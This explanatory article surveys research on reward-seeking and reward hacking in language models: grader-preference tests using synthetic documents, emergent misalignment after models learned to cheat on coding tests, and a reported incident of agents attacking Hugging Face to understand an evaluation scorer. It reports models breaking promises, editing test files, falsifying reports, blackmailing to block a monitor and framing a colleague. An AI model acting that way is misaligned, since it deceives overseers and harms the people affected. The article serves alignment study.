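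The researchers taught models the grader's preference through synthetic document finetuning, which continues next-token training on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts that treat a claim as true. Stating the preference in the prompt would have been simpler, but some models recognized this as a test, and one decided to side with users because it expected graders to reward that choice. The documents described what the grader rewards but didn't show models acting on it, because a model might have copied the behavior.

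The first tests used matters of taste in Python code, such as single or double quotation marks. The researchers trained two copies of each model. One copy learned that the grader prefers double quotes and users prefer single ones, and the other learned the reverse. They set the two preferences against each other because a model that knew only the grader's preference might assume that users shared it. If R is the share of programs with double quotes, the gap between the copies is

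logit R(grader prefers double) − logit R(grader prefers single)

where logit R is log(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used log-odds because a share that is already near 0 or 100 percent can't move much further.

To check the method, they trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the test correctly identified whom each version was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the test showed the version trained to please users slightly favoring the grader. The original model already leaned toward the grader, and this training may have been too weak to overcome that.

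The researchers then tested four checkpoints, or saved copies, from an o3 training run that targeted capabilities, with no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the average gap in favor of the grader grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest, whether the documents set the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership or EU law (the control). The gaps changed much less when the documents set two of those three against each other. The late model had therefore become more responsive to the grader in particular.

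Another experiment tested honesty instead of code style. The model needed a file-editing tool to finish a task, but a supervisor would grant the necessary rights only if the model promised never to use that tool. In one set of documents, the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs, while OpenAI leaders demand honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. The table shows how often the model broke its promise and the gap calculated with the same formula.

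| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing (%) | Grader rewards honesty (%) | Gap in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40 | 24 | 0.75 |
| Late | 87 | 9 | 4.2 |

The late model mostly did what it had learned the grader would reward, even when OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. In one transcript, it described its plan as deception and carried it out. The result was similar in a task where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

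The late model broke its promise about as often before it was trained on any documents as it did after learning that the grader rewards finishing. The other documents had a large effect, making it behave honestly. A developer who saw only that honest behavior could not have known that it depended on a belief about grading.

Højmark and colleagues also cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 had an internal representation of the grader. Steering the model away from this representation changed its behavior and lowered its reward in training. This suggests that the model was using information about the grader to earn rewards, although steering can also disturb other things in the model.

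These results are direct evidence that reward training can make a model follow its grader against other people's wishes. But the upward trend comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short programming problems. The researchers also had to revise their documents and training settings many times to get reliable results, so a small gap in another model might only mean that the documents didn't change its beliefs.

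The test also can't distinguish a model that values the grader's approval for its own sake from one that seeks it for another purpose, such as avoiding changes to its weights. It doesn't measure attempts to tamper with the reward, so it neither confirms nor refutes Turner's prediction.

Training a model to cheat had a similar effect. Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned to pass coding tests by editing the test files. On one feature of code style, the average gap in favor of the grader was 33 percentage points for the original gpt-oss-120b and 86 for the cheating version. For Kimi K2.5, another open model, the gap was 2 points for the original and 15 for the cheating version. Nothing in the documents was about editing tests, so the models seem to have learned something more general than how to edit them.

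### The same cheating under different instructions

Learning to cheat can also affect behavior that has little to do with graders. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published in November 2025 by MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, describes models that learned to exploit coding tests and went on to sabotage safety research and reason about harmful goals. When the training instructions presented the exploits as acceptable, the models still learned to use them but didn't develop the wider misbehavior.

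In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) repeated this with the open model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. They used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests and hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before the tests ran. They then used GRPO to train the model to pass the tests, with five runs for each condition. Afterwards they measured misbehavior in other settings. In one, the model could use blackmail to block a new system that would monitor it. In another, it could frame a human colleague for a violation to gain more influence.

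Models that learned to cheat became clearly more misaligned on the average of ten measures, while those that never discovered cheating did not. In another condition, models trained with instructions that described reward hacking as aligned behavior in this case still cheated, but they scored about the same on misalignment as models that never learned to cheat.

Training rewarded the same cheating in both conditions, so the reward alone can't explain what else the models learned. This result fits Turner's view that an update strengthens whatever produced the answer. A model that cheats without permission may be acting on a general willingness to do what its developers don't want, and training would strengthen that willingness. A model with permission can cheat while following its instructions. The explanation is plausible, but the experiment measured behavior and didn't identify which computations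 had changed.

The instructions may not have this effect in every model. Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute also found some wider misbehavior after reward hacking, but such instructions had no measurable benefit in the models they tested. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common remedies can hide this kind of misbehavior until something in the context triggers it, so a model that passes ordinary tests may still misbehave elsewhere.

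Jose and Stastny also tried to give the permission in advance. They trained the model on about 56,000 synthetic documents that described reward hacking as a way for developers to find and fix flaws. The model then spoke favorably of reward hacking, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their measure of misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for models that had learned to cheat without seeing the documents.

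Documents could still affect what the model learned from cheating when they created a new association. Another set described reward hackers as people who judge actions by their consequences. After learning to cheat, a model trained on these documents gave consequentialist answers to ethical questions more often. Jose and Stastny suggest that synthetic documents can create new associations more easily than they can replace old ones, such as the link between cheating and bad character.

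This is relevant to Højmark and colleagues' results because they used the same technique to change beliefs. Their test is less vulnerable to the problem, since they measured behavior directly after training on the documents and most of the preferences they taught were new. But Jose and Stastny's result shows that a model can state and defend a belief without that belief controlling what it learns next, so asking a model whether it cares about reward is a poor way to find out.

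Evidence from outside such experiments is harder to interpret. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, a report from METR and Redwood Research, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked mainly to understand how their evaluation's scorer worked. Agents that wanted high scores would have had a reason to learn this, but so would agents that saw passing the evaluation as their assigned task, because the scorer determined what counted as a pass.
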